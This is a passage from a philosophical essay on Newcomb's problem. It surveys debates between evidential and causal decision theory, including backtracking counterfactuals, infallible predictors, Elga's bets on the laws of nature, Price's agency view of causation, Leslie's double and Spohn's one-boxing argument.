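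Horgan could also argue, as defenders of EDT do, that once a smoker has noticed her desire to smoke, she learns nothing more about the gene by acting on it. If 70% of people with the desire carry the gene, then with the same utilities smoking is worth 0.7 × (−9) + 0.3 × 1 = −6, and abstaining is worth 0.7 × (−10) = −7. Smoking is now the better choice on the backtracking reading.

According to thiagovscoelho, José Luis Bermúdez has argued that this defence is always available, because the smoker can face a conflict between the two theories only if she knows her own utilities, and those already include how much she would like to smoke. Lewis doubted that people know their motives so well, since unconscious desires can also move them. A gene that acts through an unconscious desire would defeat Horgan's defence as it defeats EDT's.

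A better defence is that Horgan could restrict step 4 to cases where the match holds whatever reasoning leads to the act. The smoking statistics come from people who smoked for ordinary reasons. If the player abstained because an argument in decision theory persuaded her, that would be little reason to think that she lacked the gene. A very good predictor, by contrast, would have foreseen that the same argument would persuade her to take one box.

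This defence answers the ordinary smoking case. If the gene matched the outcome of the smoker's reasoning as closely as the predictor does, Horgan would have to tell her to abstain, but that case is so strange that the intuition in favour of smoking is much weaker. However, the defence gives him no advantage over EDT, because an evidential decision theorist can say the same about which statistics apply to her. It also needs facts about how the reasoning, the act and the forecast are connected, which a general theory of counterfactuals does not provide.

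In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue that a rational person's psychological make-up influences both the prediction and her choice, and that the backtracking counterfactuals are true because her beliefs, intentions and choices cohere over time. Their argument requires that the predictor's success is not due to luck. If it were, they would take both boxes.

Viger and colleagues compare the choice to the follow-through in a golf swing. The ball has already left by then, yet a golfer who means to stop at the moment of impact hits it badly. Likewise, they say, a player must be disposed to take one box and then actually take it. The comparison explains why planning to stop is a mistake. But a golfer who swings properly and then stops because of a sudden pain does not spoil the shot, and the two-boxer's claim is about a player in her position, whose interview with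 the predictor is over. Viger and colleagues would reply that a rational player's choice is never cut off from her earlier states in this way. But the smoker's choice is also connected to an earlier state of hers, so they still need to explain why the smoker's case is different.

### Can the two-boxer justify her aim?

Noonan, in *Two-boxing is irrational*, also questions the standard reading, but tries to defeat the two-boxer without rejecting that reading. Before she has made up her mind, a player seems entitled to say both "if I were to take one box I would get a million" and "if I were to take both I would get only a thousand". Gibbard and Harper must say that the one about the act she won't perform is false. Noonan doubts that English conditionals work this way. If someone is obsessive about sleeping for eight hours, it sounds true that he would have gone to bed earlier if he had got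 up earlier. But Noonan doesn't press the point, because Gibbard and Harper can stipulate what their conditional means.

Noonan's own argument is about the two-boxer's aims. She expects to get $1,000 and believes that she will get a million if she takes one box, so her aim must be to get more than she *would* if she took one box, not to get the most money. He holds that such an aim justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it gives her another aim that she can state without "would".

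He illustrates this with a businessman who wants to do better than his rival would in his place. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million by honest effort or $3 million dishonestly, and he thinks the rival would make $1 million. His aim therefore gives him the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but leaves both of the others open.

Once the player has decided to take both boxes, she believes that the opaque box is empty and that she would get nothing by taking it alone. This gives her the plain aim of getting more than nothing. But Noonan says she still can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes only the opaque box, because the predictor's record supports that as strongly as before. The aim is therefore no reason to prefer both boxes. A one-boxer, however, can name the plain aim of getting a million, which she doesn't expect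 to achieve by taking both.

A two-boxer should reject Noonan's step about what one-boxing can achieve. She believes the opaque box is empty, so taking it alone would get her nothing, and the aim of getting more than nothing does favour taking both. Noonan relies instead on the indicative conditional "if I take one box, I will get a million". Lewis had already located the disagreement here, saying that one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals and two-boxers by counterfactual ones. Anyone who refused to act on the indicative conditional before reading Noonan has the same reason to refuse afterwards.

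Noonan's argument also assumes that the two prizes are of the same kind, and that the player cares only about her total winnings. But Horgan's prisoner could say that he is taking both boxes to eat a good meal, an aim that taking one box does not serve. Noonan accepts a similar justification when he discusses Hume's farmer, who gets a day of leisure by refusing to help his neighbour with the harvest. Noonan could still argue that the prisoner's life matters more than a meal, but he could no longer say that two-boxing has no justification at all.

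Some recent work makes the causal part of the standard reading explicit. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, considers a person in a deterministic world who could have chosen differently. It seems true that if she had, she would not have broken a law of nature or changed the initial conditions of the universe. Standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject at least one of these claims. Gallow says that both appear true when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, similarly evaluates an act by worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect.

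If we choose the nearest worlds in this way, the prediction stays the same whichever choice the player considers, and Horgan's step 4 fails. But a two-boxer who chooses them this way can't cite the counterfactuals as independent support for her causal premise, because she has used causal facts to decide which counterfactuals are true. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the usual causal dominance principle and defend two-boxing with a different one, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. The actual value of an act that the player doesn't perform is presumably what it would have brought her, and if so, a backtracker can dispute their argument too.

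## Can you choose otherwise than a reliable predictor foresaw?

Horgan and Lewis disagreed about what would happen if the player chose differently, and both took for granted that she could. Someone who thinks that a nearly perfect predictor has already foreseen her choice may doubt even that. Three claims about her position are easy to confuse:

- She will do what the predictor foresaw.
- She cannot do anything else.
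- She can do something else, but if she did, the predictor would have foreseen that instead.

### Fallible and infallible predictors

Suppose the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so the million is there. According to the dominance argument, the player would be $1,000 better off taking both boxes. That can be true even if she is about to take only one, and two-boxers grant that people nearly always do what the predictor foresaw. But they must hold that she can do otherwise, because dominance holds only between available acts. Most two-boxers also reject Horgan's backtracking reading, on which the forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently.

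If the predictor is fallible, the player can plausibly do something other than what it foresaw. When the predictor is right 99% of the time, about one player in a hundred does so. Even a perfect record wouldn't show that a mismatch is impossible, just as someone who has never missed a train can still miss one tomorrow. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls a predictor inerrant if it is in fact always right and infallible if it could not be wrong.

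If the predictor is infallible, it is impossible to leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing, the two payoffs that Horgan's one-boxer disregards. Papers on this case include Hubin and Ross's "Newcomb's Perfect Predictor" (1985) and Arif Ahmed's "Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem" (2015).

If an infallible predictor foresaw one-boxing, it must be true that the player takes one box, but it doesn't follow that she had to. Similarly, if a man knows that his wife is asleep, she must be asleep, because nobody can know a falsehood, but she could still have stayed up. Don Locke gave a better argument in 1978 that the player cannot choose otherwise. Once the predictor has made its forecast, nobody can alter it, and if the predictor is absolutely infallible, acting against the forecast is just as impossible. Anyone who holds that she can still choose otherwise has to explain how the forecast could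 depend on a later choice.

### Craig on foreknowledge

William Lane Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, offered such an explanation for the case where the predictor is God. He borrowed an argument from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga:

1. If she took both boxes, God would have believed that she would.
2. If she took both boxes and God had believed that she would, God would have put nothing in the opaque box.
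3. So if she took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty.

A parallel argument shows that if she took one box, the million would be there. Mackie and others had objected that this requires backward causation. Craig replied that the sentence "she will take one box" was true yesterday because she takes one box today, and that this relation between a truth and the fact it describes is not causal. God knows all truths, so God knew this one. If she were going to take both boxes, a different sentence would have been true and God would have believed that one. God's foreknowledge implies that she *will* not take both boxes, but it does not imply that she *could* not.

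This answers Locke if a past belief can depend on a later choice in the way Craig describes. Fischer thinks it can't. *Fischer and Fate* describes him as holding that if an infallible being exists, people can do only what they actually do.

Even if Craig is right about freedom, his case for one-boxing does not extend to an ordinary predictor. God's belief depends on the choice itself, whereas a psychologist's forecast depends on what the player was like when he examined her. Nozick had already said that there is no problem if the predictor sees the future, and one should simply take one box. A causal decision theorist could agree, because if the choice settles what is in the box, it matters little to her whether we call the dependence causal. Craig also recommended one-boxing with an ordinary predictor, but there he relied on Horgan's argument for backtracking and on redrawing the payoff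 table.

Craig also accepted the awkward consequence that if a player saw the million in the opaque box and still took both boxes, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination or otherwise unreal. A two-boxer will say that a player who sees the money has better evidence that it is there than for any theory about who put it there.

### Can a two-boxer accept backtracking?

Fischer argued in *The Metaphysics of Free Will* (1994), and again in *Newcomb's problem: a reply to Carlson* (2001), that two-boxers don't need to win the dispute about counterfactuals. His argument starts from the principle that a person can only do things that continue the actual past. John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, so every future now open to anyone has that assassination in its past. Fischer adds that when a person deliberates, only the outcomes in the futures open to her should matter.

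If the predictor put the million in the box, it did so in every future open to the player, and she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The same is true if it left the box empty. Fischer thinks this argument works even if she would find the box empty if she took both. But he recommends taking one box if the predictor is infallible.

Carlson objected in 1998 that Fischer's assumptions contradict one another. Suppose the backtracking counterfactuals are true and the player can make either choice. If she took one box, she would be in a world where the million is there, and if she took both, she would be in a world where it isn't. She can reach either world just by making the relevant choice, so both seem open to her. But Fischer's principle allows only one of them to be open, because they have different pasts. Carlson thought Fischer could avoid the contradiction only by saying that which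 worlds are open to her depends on what she chooses, which Carlson found very implausible.

Fischer replied that Carlson confuses two sets of worlds. A counterfactual's truth depends on the nearest worlds, which may have a different past, but the worlds open to an agent must have the actual past, even if they are not the nearest. His example is a man who cannot choose to pick up a snake because of a childhood trauma. If he were to pick one up, that would show that the trauma had never happened. It doesn't follow that a world without the trauma is now open to him.

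The example doesn't quite meet the objection, because the man can't choose to pick up the snake, while Carlson was talking about choices that the player can make. But the distinction still shows that Fischer's assumptions are consistent. It can be true that the player could take both boxes with the million there, and also that if she took both boxes, the million would not be there. Similarly, a burglar can open a safe by dialling the right combination, since nothing stops his fingers, but if he tried he would get it wrong.

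The safe example also suggests a problem for Fischer's two-boxer. A burglar who could open the safe, but knows that he would fail, would be foolish to count on its contents. Similarly, a player who accepts the backtracking counterfactuals believes that she would get $1,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, so the fact that some future open to her contains $1,001,000 is a poor reason to take both. Fischer therefore has the better argument about consistency, but Carlson is closer to the truth about what a two-boxer can concede. A two-boxer does better to reject the backtracking counterfactuals, as Lewis did.

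Fischer's verdict on infallible predictors faces a different difficulty, which Fischer (2001) reports in a review of a book by Jordan Howard Sobel. Sobel agreed with Fischer about inerrant predictors, but thought that with an infallible one, Fischer's principle implies that whatever the player does is rational by default. If the million is there, the only act consistent with the actual past is taking one box, and if it isn't, the only such act is taking both. Either way she has one option, though she doesn't know which. She may hope that it is one-boxing, but under Fischer's principle, hoping for good news about an act is not a reason to choose it.

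### Betting on the laws of nature

The same problem arises without a predictor if determinism is true, meaning that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time settle everything that happens at other times. If the past and the laws must both stay as they are, only one act is possible. Lewis avoided this by allowing a tiny violation of the laws. Ahmed devised bets that agents lose if they make this allowance, and in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), Elga used variants of these bets to prove a more general result.

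In one of Elga's cases, a woman is 90% confident in a deterministic theory. Someone asks her whether the theory is true, and she raises her hand for "yes" or keeps it down for "no". She cares only about answering correctly, so she should obviously raise her hand.

Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She can't influence the state of the world in 1900, so suppose we give H the same probability, h, whichever act she considers. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so "yes" is right with probability at most h. If she keeps her hand down, D is false whenever H is true, so "no" is right with probability at least h. Answering "no" is therefore at least as good as "yes", however confident she is in D.

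To avoid this, we could hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. D then has a probability of 0.9 whichever act she considers, so H has a probability of at least 0.9 if she raises her hand and at most 0.1 if she doesn't. But suppose she is offered a different bet that pays $1,000,000 if H is true and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the opaque box. Causal decision theorists should want her to keep her hand down, since she can't influence H and gets $1,000 more that way. But with the laws held fixed, raising her hand is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000.

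Elga proves that no other way of supposing an act will give both of the answers that causal decision theorists want. His proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected outcome on the supposition that the agent performs it, including EDT and the versions of CDT due to Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and James Joyce. If such a theory tells her to keep her hand down in the second bet however large the prize for H is, then H can't be more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she keeps it down. Otherwise, a large enough prize would make raising it better. The argument about h then applies again, and "no" is at least as good as "yes" in the first bet.

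Elga does not choose between the possible solutions. One could say that people have some influence over which laws hold, or give up two-boxing when the prize depends on the distant past, arguing that hardly anyone has such strange preferences. One could also hold the laws fixed in the first bet and the past in the second, but then one would have to say what to do when a single choice combines the two. Joyce has argued that if D is true the woman has no real decision, because one of her acts is impossible. On that view, she should consider only the cases in which D is false, which is odd when she is 90% confident that D is true.

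### Fusco's reply

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco rejects Elga's assumption that the woman evaluates both bets with the same probabilities. Learning what the prizes are can change what she expects to do, and therefore what she thinks a predictor foresaw.

Fusco's example is a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% confident that she will stay there this evening and that an excellent predictor has foreseen it. She could instead take a free bus to Secaucus. The predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw that she would go. The causal expected value of staying is $7.50, and that of going is $3.75. As she becomes surer that she will stay, staying looks even better.

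Suppose instead that a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it foresaw that she would stay, and that another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever it foresaw. Going is now better by $5, and as she sets off she becomes surer that the predictor foresaw it. So she starts with the same beliefs in both cases but stays in one and goes in the other, and her final beliefs are different. If she faced both offers at once, neither act would dominate given the combined payoffs. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that nobody can make both of the desired choices with the same probabilities at the moment of choosing, and that an agent can still start from the same beliefs and make both.

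This is right about New Jersey, but it doesn't seem to work for the bet on the laws. The argument about h used only one bet and one set of probabilities. However sure the woman has become that she will raise her hand, "no" is still at least as good as "yes" if H has the same probability on both suppositions. Fusco accepts that supposing an act should not change the probability of anything the agent knows to be causally independent of it, and H is a claim about 1900. She also accepts that D and H can't both be true on the supposition that the hand stays down. The New Jersey cases avoid this problem because their prizes depend only on the forecasts. In the bet on the laws, the prize depends on whether D is true, so it matters whether a different act would go with different laws or with a different past. Fusco declines to say which, because she thinks the practical question doesn't depend on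 it.

### What if the past settles your choice?

Kment holds fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature. On this view, the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. In the bet on the past, she therefore considers raising her hand only in cases where the past and the laws allow it.

This makes the right theory depend on what she believes about determinism. Kment's rule gives the same values as EDT if she is certain that facts beyond her influence settle which act she performs, and the same values as CDT if she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, the value of an act is an average of the two, weighted by her confidence that such facts settle her act, given that they allow it. A determinist should therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor is only 99% reliable, and someone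 certain that the past leaves her choice open should take both.

Not much belief in determinism is needed to favour one box. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time whether or not determinism is true, and that she thinks either choice equally likely if it is. Let w be the weight on the evidential values. One-boxing gains $979,000 on the evidential sum and loses $1,000 on the causal one, so it is better when:

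w × $979,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000

This holds when w is more than 1 in 980, that is, when she gives determinism a chance of more than about 1 in 490. So most people who are unsure about determinism should take one box, even if they don't believe in a trapdoor or in any influence on the contents.

Under Kment's rule, an agent betting on the laws should sometimes bet against the more probable theory. In one of his examples, the agent gives a 60% chance that a deterministic theory is true and the past makes her deny it, a 10% chance that it is true and the past makes her assert it, and a 30% chance that it is false and the past leaves her free. When she considers asserting the theory, she must set aside the first possibility, which leaves a 10/40, or one-quarter, chance that asserting it is right. When she considers denying it, she must set aside the second, which leaves a 30/90, or one-third,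 chance that denying it is right. So she should deny a theory that she thinks is 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but anyone who trusted the original intuition about betting on the laws will probably see it as a drawback.

The smoker's gene is a harder test for Kment's rule. Suppose the smoker can't detect how the gene affects her and is convinced that facts beyond her influence settle whether she smokes. Under Kment's rule, as under EDT, she should then give up smoking, even though she enjoys it and it does her no harm. Under the same rule, a smoker who is certain that determinism is false should keep smoking, although the gene and the risk of cancer are the same for both.

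## Could taking one box count as a cause of the million?

Kment's rule holds fixed whatever the decision does not causally affect, so it relies on a prior judgement about what causes what. That judgement usually looks easy in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast came before the choice. But as with Mackie's seers, a causal decision theorist would take one box if the choice caused the forecast. Huw Price has argued since 1991 that, on a proper understanding of causes, the choice can count as one. He makes the argument most fully in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011).

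### Dummett's envelopes

The idea builds on an example that the philosopher Michael Dummett published in 1954. Price and Yang Liu revived it in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018). A man discovers that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. He keeps this up for months and finds no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to go on saying the word to keep the letter from being a bill, even though someone had posted it the day before.

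One objection is that the envelope already contains a bill or doesn't, so saying "Click!" is either redundant or useless. Dummett replied that the man claims to prevent anyone from having sent a bill, and need not claim to turn a bill into a letter from a friend. Saying "Click!" is good evidence that there is no bill, and he can produce this evidence whenever he likes.

Price and Liu turn the example into a version of Newcomb's problem by charging the man tuppence for each "Click!". Keeping silent now dominates, because it saves him tuppence whatever the envelope contains. But if bills cost him more than tuppence per envelope on average, people who pay to say the word end up better off.

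In 1954 Dummett called the relation "quasi-causation" because he thought a cause had to start a process leading to its effect, and no process runs from the word back to the sender. By the time he wrote "Bringing About the Past" (1964), he was willing to call such cases backwards causation, but his practical advice stayed the same. If a causal decision theorist calls the relation quasi-causation, she must tell the man to save his tuppence, but if she calls it backwards causation, she must tell him to spend it. She therefore needs a reason to choose one term over the other.

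### Causes as means

Price looks for that reason in action. On his agency view, A causes B if, other things being equal, bringing about A would be an effective means to B for an agent who wanted B. For Price, saying that striking a match causes a flame means that striking it is a good way to get one. Most philosophers agree that causes and effective means go together in ordinary cases, but they usually think striking the match is a good way to get a flame because it causes one.

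His more exact definition uses the probabilities of evidential decision theory. B causally depends on A if an expert agent, when calculating the evidential value of bringing about A, would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B). The probabilities must be the right ones for someone deciding whether to do A, and these can differ from the raw statistics.

A causal decision theorist who accepts this can reach one-boxing as follows:

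1. She should weight each outcome by how far her act would bring it about.
2. An act tends to bring about an outcome if the outcome is more probable given the act, from the standpoint of someone deciding whether to perform it.
3. Suppose the forecast matches her choice 99% of the time, however she comes to make it.
4. From her standpoint, the million then has a probability of 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both.
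5. So taking one box causes the million to be there.
6. Her causal formula then gives the same values as EDT, so she should take one box.

She also rejects the two-boxer's claim that a successful one-boxer would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. In her view, the one-boxer would have lost nearly a million. Horgan recommended acting as if the choice could influence the forecast, without claiming that it does. Price claims that it does, so he regards these counterfactuals as ordinary causal ones.

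James Joyce's definition of a Newcomb problem requires the player to believe that her act will not affect the forecast, so the player in these six steps isn't facing one. Price treats this as a question of labelling, but it means his argument can't persuade someone who is sure, in her own sense of "cause", that the choice causes nothing in the box.

### Which correlations count?

Without the restriction in step 2, a smoker could cause herself to lack the cancer gene by giving up cigarettes. Price agrees that this would be idiotic. He argues that someone deliberating can't treat her act as correlated with an earlier state she could find out about, because she could then do the opposite of what the state indicated. She should rely only on correlations that would survive if a random device chose for her. If a lottery assigned people to smoke or abstain, the gene would be equally common in both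 groups, so abstaining is not a way to avoid having it.

This argument is hard to apply to the boxes, because a player with a peephole could see what the opaque box holds and then choose against the prediction. Price concedes that if both boxes were transparent, it would be unclear whether the player could believe the story and still think she had a choice.

The lottery test supports one-boxing only for some predictors. Price assumes a seer who knows the choice even when a random process makes it. A predictor who relies on psychology could not foresee the result of a lottery, so people assigned to one box would find the million no more often than people assigned to both. Price accepts that the player should take both boxes in such cases.

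That concession is hard to defend. Suppose a psychologist correctly predicts 99% of the people who think the problem through, but does no better than chance with people who let a lottery decide. A player who thinks it through belongs to the first group, so if she takes Price's advice, she will almost certainly leave with $1,000, while people who reason their way to one box will usually leave with a million. Price relies on the same kind of contrast when he argues against two-boxers.

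Price and Liu avoid the difficulty by asking how people fare if they choose *for the evidential reason*. People who want to smoke but abstain to make cancer less probable have the gene as often as smokers do. But people who take one box to make the million more probable usually get it, if the psychologist can foresee that reasoning.

| Correlation | Holds if a lottery picks the act? | Holds if people act for the evidential reason? |
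|---|---|---|
| Smoking and the gene | No | No |
| One-boxing and a psychologist's forecast | No | Yes |
| One-boxing and a seer's forecast | Yes | Yes |

The second test also has a problem. The psychologist based his forecast on the player's character, and among people who choose for the evidential reason, one-boxing is also good evidence of having had the character that leads him to predict it. So, by this test, the player would have to say that taking one box causes her to have had that character when he examined her.

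### Is this still causation?

The obvious objection is that such causes are no longer connected with physical influence. No process runs from the choice back to the forecast, and the player's earlier state already explains why the two match. Price grants that the concept of cause has other ties, perhaps to physics, and that people may prefer to keep them in strange cases, but he thinks they must then allow exceptions to causal decision theory. Spohn's causal graph also contains an arrow that seems to run backwards in time, but he gets it by relocating the decision.

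Price supports this by an analogy with chance. Lewis's Principal Principle says that our confidence in an event should normally match its known chance. But suppose a trustworthy crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. Lewis would keep the chance at one half and make an exception to the rule, while Ned Hall would keep the rule and deny that the chance is one half. Both would expect tails. Only a very stubborn person would accept an even bet on heads because the coin is fair, and Price thinks the two-boxer is equally stubborn about causes.

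Price and Liu argue that the two-boxer faces a dilemma. If she defines causes independently of rational choice, for example by requiring that they never come later than their effects, she must explain why rational choice should always respect that requirement, even in the "Click!" case. If she instead defines causes as effective means, she can't cite the causal facts to show that one-boxing is ineffective, because its effectiveness is the point in dispute.

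The two-boxer will probably choose the independent definition and explain that she wants money, and that an act with no influence on the box leaves its contents as they are. Price and Liu would answer that this last claim is a counterfactual the one-boxer disputes, which leads back to Horgan's stalemate. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) argue that two-boxing therefore remains a coherent policy. They say Price's case depends on the assumption that causal dependence is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen, which a two-boxer can reject.

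The dilemma also means that the agency view gives no reason to take one box that is independent of EDT. If "cause" means "effective means", we have to show that one-boxing is effective before we can call it a cause, and the argument for that comes from EDT. Causal decision theory then has no advice of its own in disputed cases. Price welcomes this because he wants to reconcile the two theories. He still gives causal knowledge a practical role, since someone who knows that a gene causes both smoking and cancer is less likely to misread the statistics.

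### Gallow on knowing the future

A more direct reply to the crystal ball analogy draws on Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, which argues that foreknowledge, or knowledge of the future caused by the future events, creates no new problem for causal decision theory. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and a reliable oracle has said that it will land tails. If the theory valued the bet by the coin's chances, the bet would be worth $25, and accepting it would be absurd. But betting does not influence how the coin lands. Gallow therefore holds the result fixed and weights each possible result by the agent's confidence in it, so the bet is worth −$50 and she declines. A two-boxer can therefore also act on what a crystal ball shows. Gallow does not claim that every existing version of the theory gives this answer, and he thinks Lewis's needs amending.

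Price describes a harder case. An agent can bet on heads to win $100, bet on tails to win $50, or not bet, and she loses nothing if her bet fails. Satan truthfully tells her that when she bets, this fair coin lands tails about 99% of the time. By evidential expected value, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Price thinks a causal decision theorist has to use a probability of one half and bet on heads, because Satan's figure is conditional on her betting.

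But her overall confidence in tails depends on how likely she thinks she is to bet. If that probability is c, and the coin behaves normally when she doesn't bet, her confidence in tails is 0.99c + 0.5(1 − c). Tails is the better bet when this exceeds two-thirds, meaning c is above about 0.34. Since betting is free, she should be nearly certain that she will bet, so she should bet on tails. She can reach this sensible answer by holding the coin's result fixed, as Gallow does, without treating her bet as a cause of that result.

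A real conflict remains when the news depends on *which* act she chooses. Gallow takes an example from John Roberts. On Christmas Eve there are two presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy you want and the other contains coal. You have a sticker to put on either present, and the oracle says that the one you put it on contains the toy. Roberts argues that putting the sticker on your own present is a rational way to get the toy, and infers that doing so causes Santa to have given you the toy.

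Gallow compares this with a case that needs no oracle. Two boxes each contain $100 if a predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right. Under EDT, you should pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see inside would think you were wasting your money, whatever she saw. You control what you will have reason to believe about the boxes, but not what is in them. Gallow says the same about the sticker, and a causal decision theorist who already rejects paying for the left box has no new reason to worry.

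Foreknowledge can also make causal decision theory's advice unstable. A pauper has a 10% chance of surviving a battle without armour and a 90% chance with it, and the oracle says he will survive. If he values his life ten times as much as the savings the armour would cost, he should buy it, according to causal decision theory, only if he is more than 20% confident that he will buy it. Gallow considers this instability a defect, but an old one, since it also appears when Death waits for a traveller in whichever of two cities he predicted she would choose. The more confident she is of going to one city, the better the other looks.

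These comparisons show that a causal decision theorist can treat foreknowledge consistently, but they don't refute the agency view, because Gallow assumes that the sticker has no influence on the gift. Price could also reject the friend's verdict. Dummett held that we can coherently think of ourselves as bringing about a past event only if we can't find out beforehand whether it happened, and the friend has already looked. A two-boxer will find it odd that paying $90 could be worthwhile only until somebody looks in the box.

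### Leslie's double

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie wanted the practical benefits of backward causation without backward causation itself. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), he imagines crossing a plain and reaching what looks like an enormous mirror. When he touches it he feels flesh, because the universe is symmetrical and deterministic and he has met his double, who does whatever he does. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, a second bird dies in the other half of the universe.

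The thrower does not cause the far bird's death, because his double throws the stone that kills it. But if he wants that bird dead, he only has to throw his own stone. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing", meaning that one agent ensures what another does without causing it. Unlike ordinary causation, it runs in both directions, so the double also ensures that the thrower throws.

Leslie describes a player who has faced Newcomb's boxes 20,000 times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, a note in the opaque box from "Professor Laplace" has correctly stated his choice. Laplace could predict the choices with a computer model of the player and his surroundings that runs faster than the player does. By taking the visible $1,000, the player ensures that the model has already taken its simulated $1,000. The professor sees the model's choice and leaves the opaque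 box empty, and this last step is ordinary causation. Leslie concludes that the player should take one box.

This account treats Newcomb's problem differently from the case of the smoker's gene. Leslie holds that an agent can ensure someone else's behaviour when it arises from similar factors, but cannot ensure the factors themselves. If a gene leads people to smoke and also gives them a disease, your smoking might tend to ensure that your identical twin smokes. It would not tend to ensure that your twin has the gene or the disease.

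The restriction makes the advice depend on the predictor's method. If Laplace only tested for a gene that makes people take one box, nothing would be copying the player's behaviour, and the player would have no reason of Leslie's kind to leave the $1,000. Leslie does accept crude copies. He sees no practical difference between a computer that errs 8% of the time because of voltage fluctuations and one that errs as often because its model is rough, and he would take one box even if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. But he gives no clear way to tell whether something like a psychologist's questionnaire is a rough model or a mere sign.

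A two-boxer can also question the word "ensure", which Leslie uses to mean that if he threw, his double would too. Suppose neither actually throws. On Lewis's standard reading of counterfactuals, the tiny breach of law that let Leslie throw would happen only in his own half, and the double would stay still. Leslie replies that the double could not fail to throw, *given that he is a double*, so he is holding the match fixed, as Horgan did.

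His story is nevertheless harder for the two-boxer to answer than Horgan's argument. She has to say that someone who wants only the far bird dead has no reason to throw a stone, although she is certain that the bird will die if he throws and live if he doesn't. She can use Gallow's distinction between controlling one's beliefs and controlling the world to defend this, but few people facing such a double would choose not to throw.

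## How does Spohn get one-boxing out of causal decision theory?

Price and Leslie tried to show that the player's choice can cause, or at least ensure, something that the predictor did earlier, but Wolfgang Spohn thinks it would be absurd to bring backward causation into Newcomb's problem. He became a two-boxer in 1976, when he developed his own version of causal decision theory in his doctoral thesis, and he accepted the usual reply that one-boxers are richer only because the set-up rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) wrote that this reply had come to sound self-pitying to him, and argued that causal decision theorists should take one box.

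Spohn separates the player's decision from her later act of taking the boxes, which only carries the decision out. If she makes up her mind before the forecast, and the predictor responds to her state of mind, then her decision influences the forecast through ordinary forward causation.

### Two principles that lead to both boxes

Spohn begins with two principles he regards as the core of his kind of causal decision theory. One is that an agent assigns no probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. She forms an intention from her beliefs and desires, and may then predict that she will act on it. Because this prediction played no part in forming the intention, it doesn't belong in her decision model. Levi defended the same idea under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

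The other principle is that acts have no causes in the model, meaning no arrows run into the variable for the act. Spohn derives this from the ban on probabilities for acts. An arrow from the player's character to her act would require a probability for each act given each character, and her model contains no such probabilities. Her act may still have causes, but the model leaves them out.

An example shows how the principles favour two-boxing. Suppose 1,000 people have played, and half of them have a character that inclines them towards one box. The predictor recognises this character without error, and 90% of players act in character.

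| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 450 | 50 |
| Took both boxes | 50 | 450 |

An observer who knows the causal graph can calculate the probability of any course of events by multiplying three factors:

P(character) × P(forecast | character) × P(act | character)

The player has to strike out the last factor, because it gives a probability for her own act. Spohn described this step in his thesis, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later called it truncation. The two remaining factors don't include the act, so the chance of the million is 0.5 whatever she does. One box is then worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. In general, if no arrows run into the act, it is probabilistically independent of everything that isn't its effect.

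Spohn argues only briefly for the principles because he thinks nearly all decision theorists except Jeffrey already accept them. Such wide agreement is doubtful today. Fusco's example of the woman in Hoboken depends on her confidence that she will stay there, and Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls it natural to assume that agents can assign probabilities to their own future acts. But someone who rejects the ban on such probabilities can still cut the arrows into the act, as Sjölander does, and reach the same verdict about the boxes.

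### Deciding at midnight, drinking at noon

Spohn uses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka to show that a decision can have effects that the act lacks. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get paid, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money.

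If you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. The contract also forbids separate incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, and tricks such as hiring a hypnotist. Kavka thought you would probably fail, because he saw an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but when the afternoon comes you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. He concluded that we can't intend whatever we want to, just as we can't believe whatever we want to.

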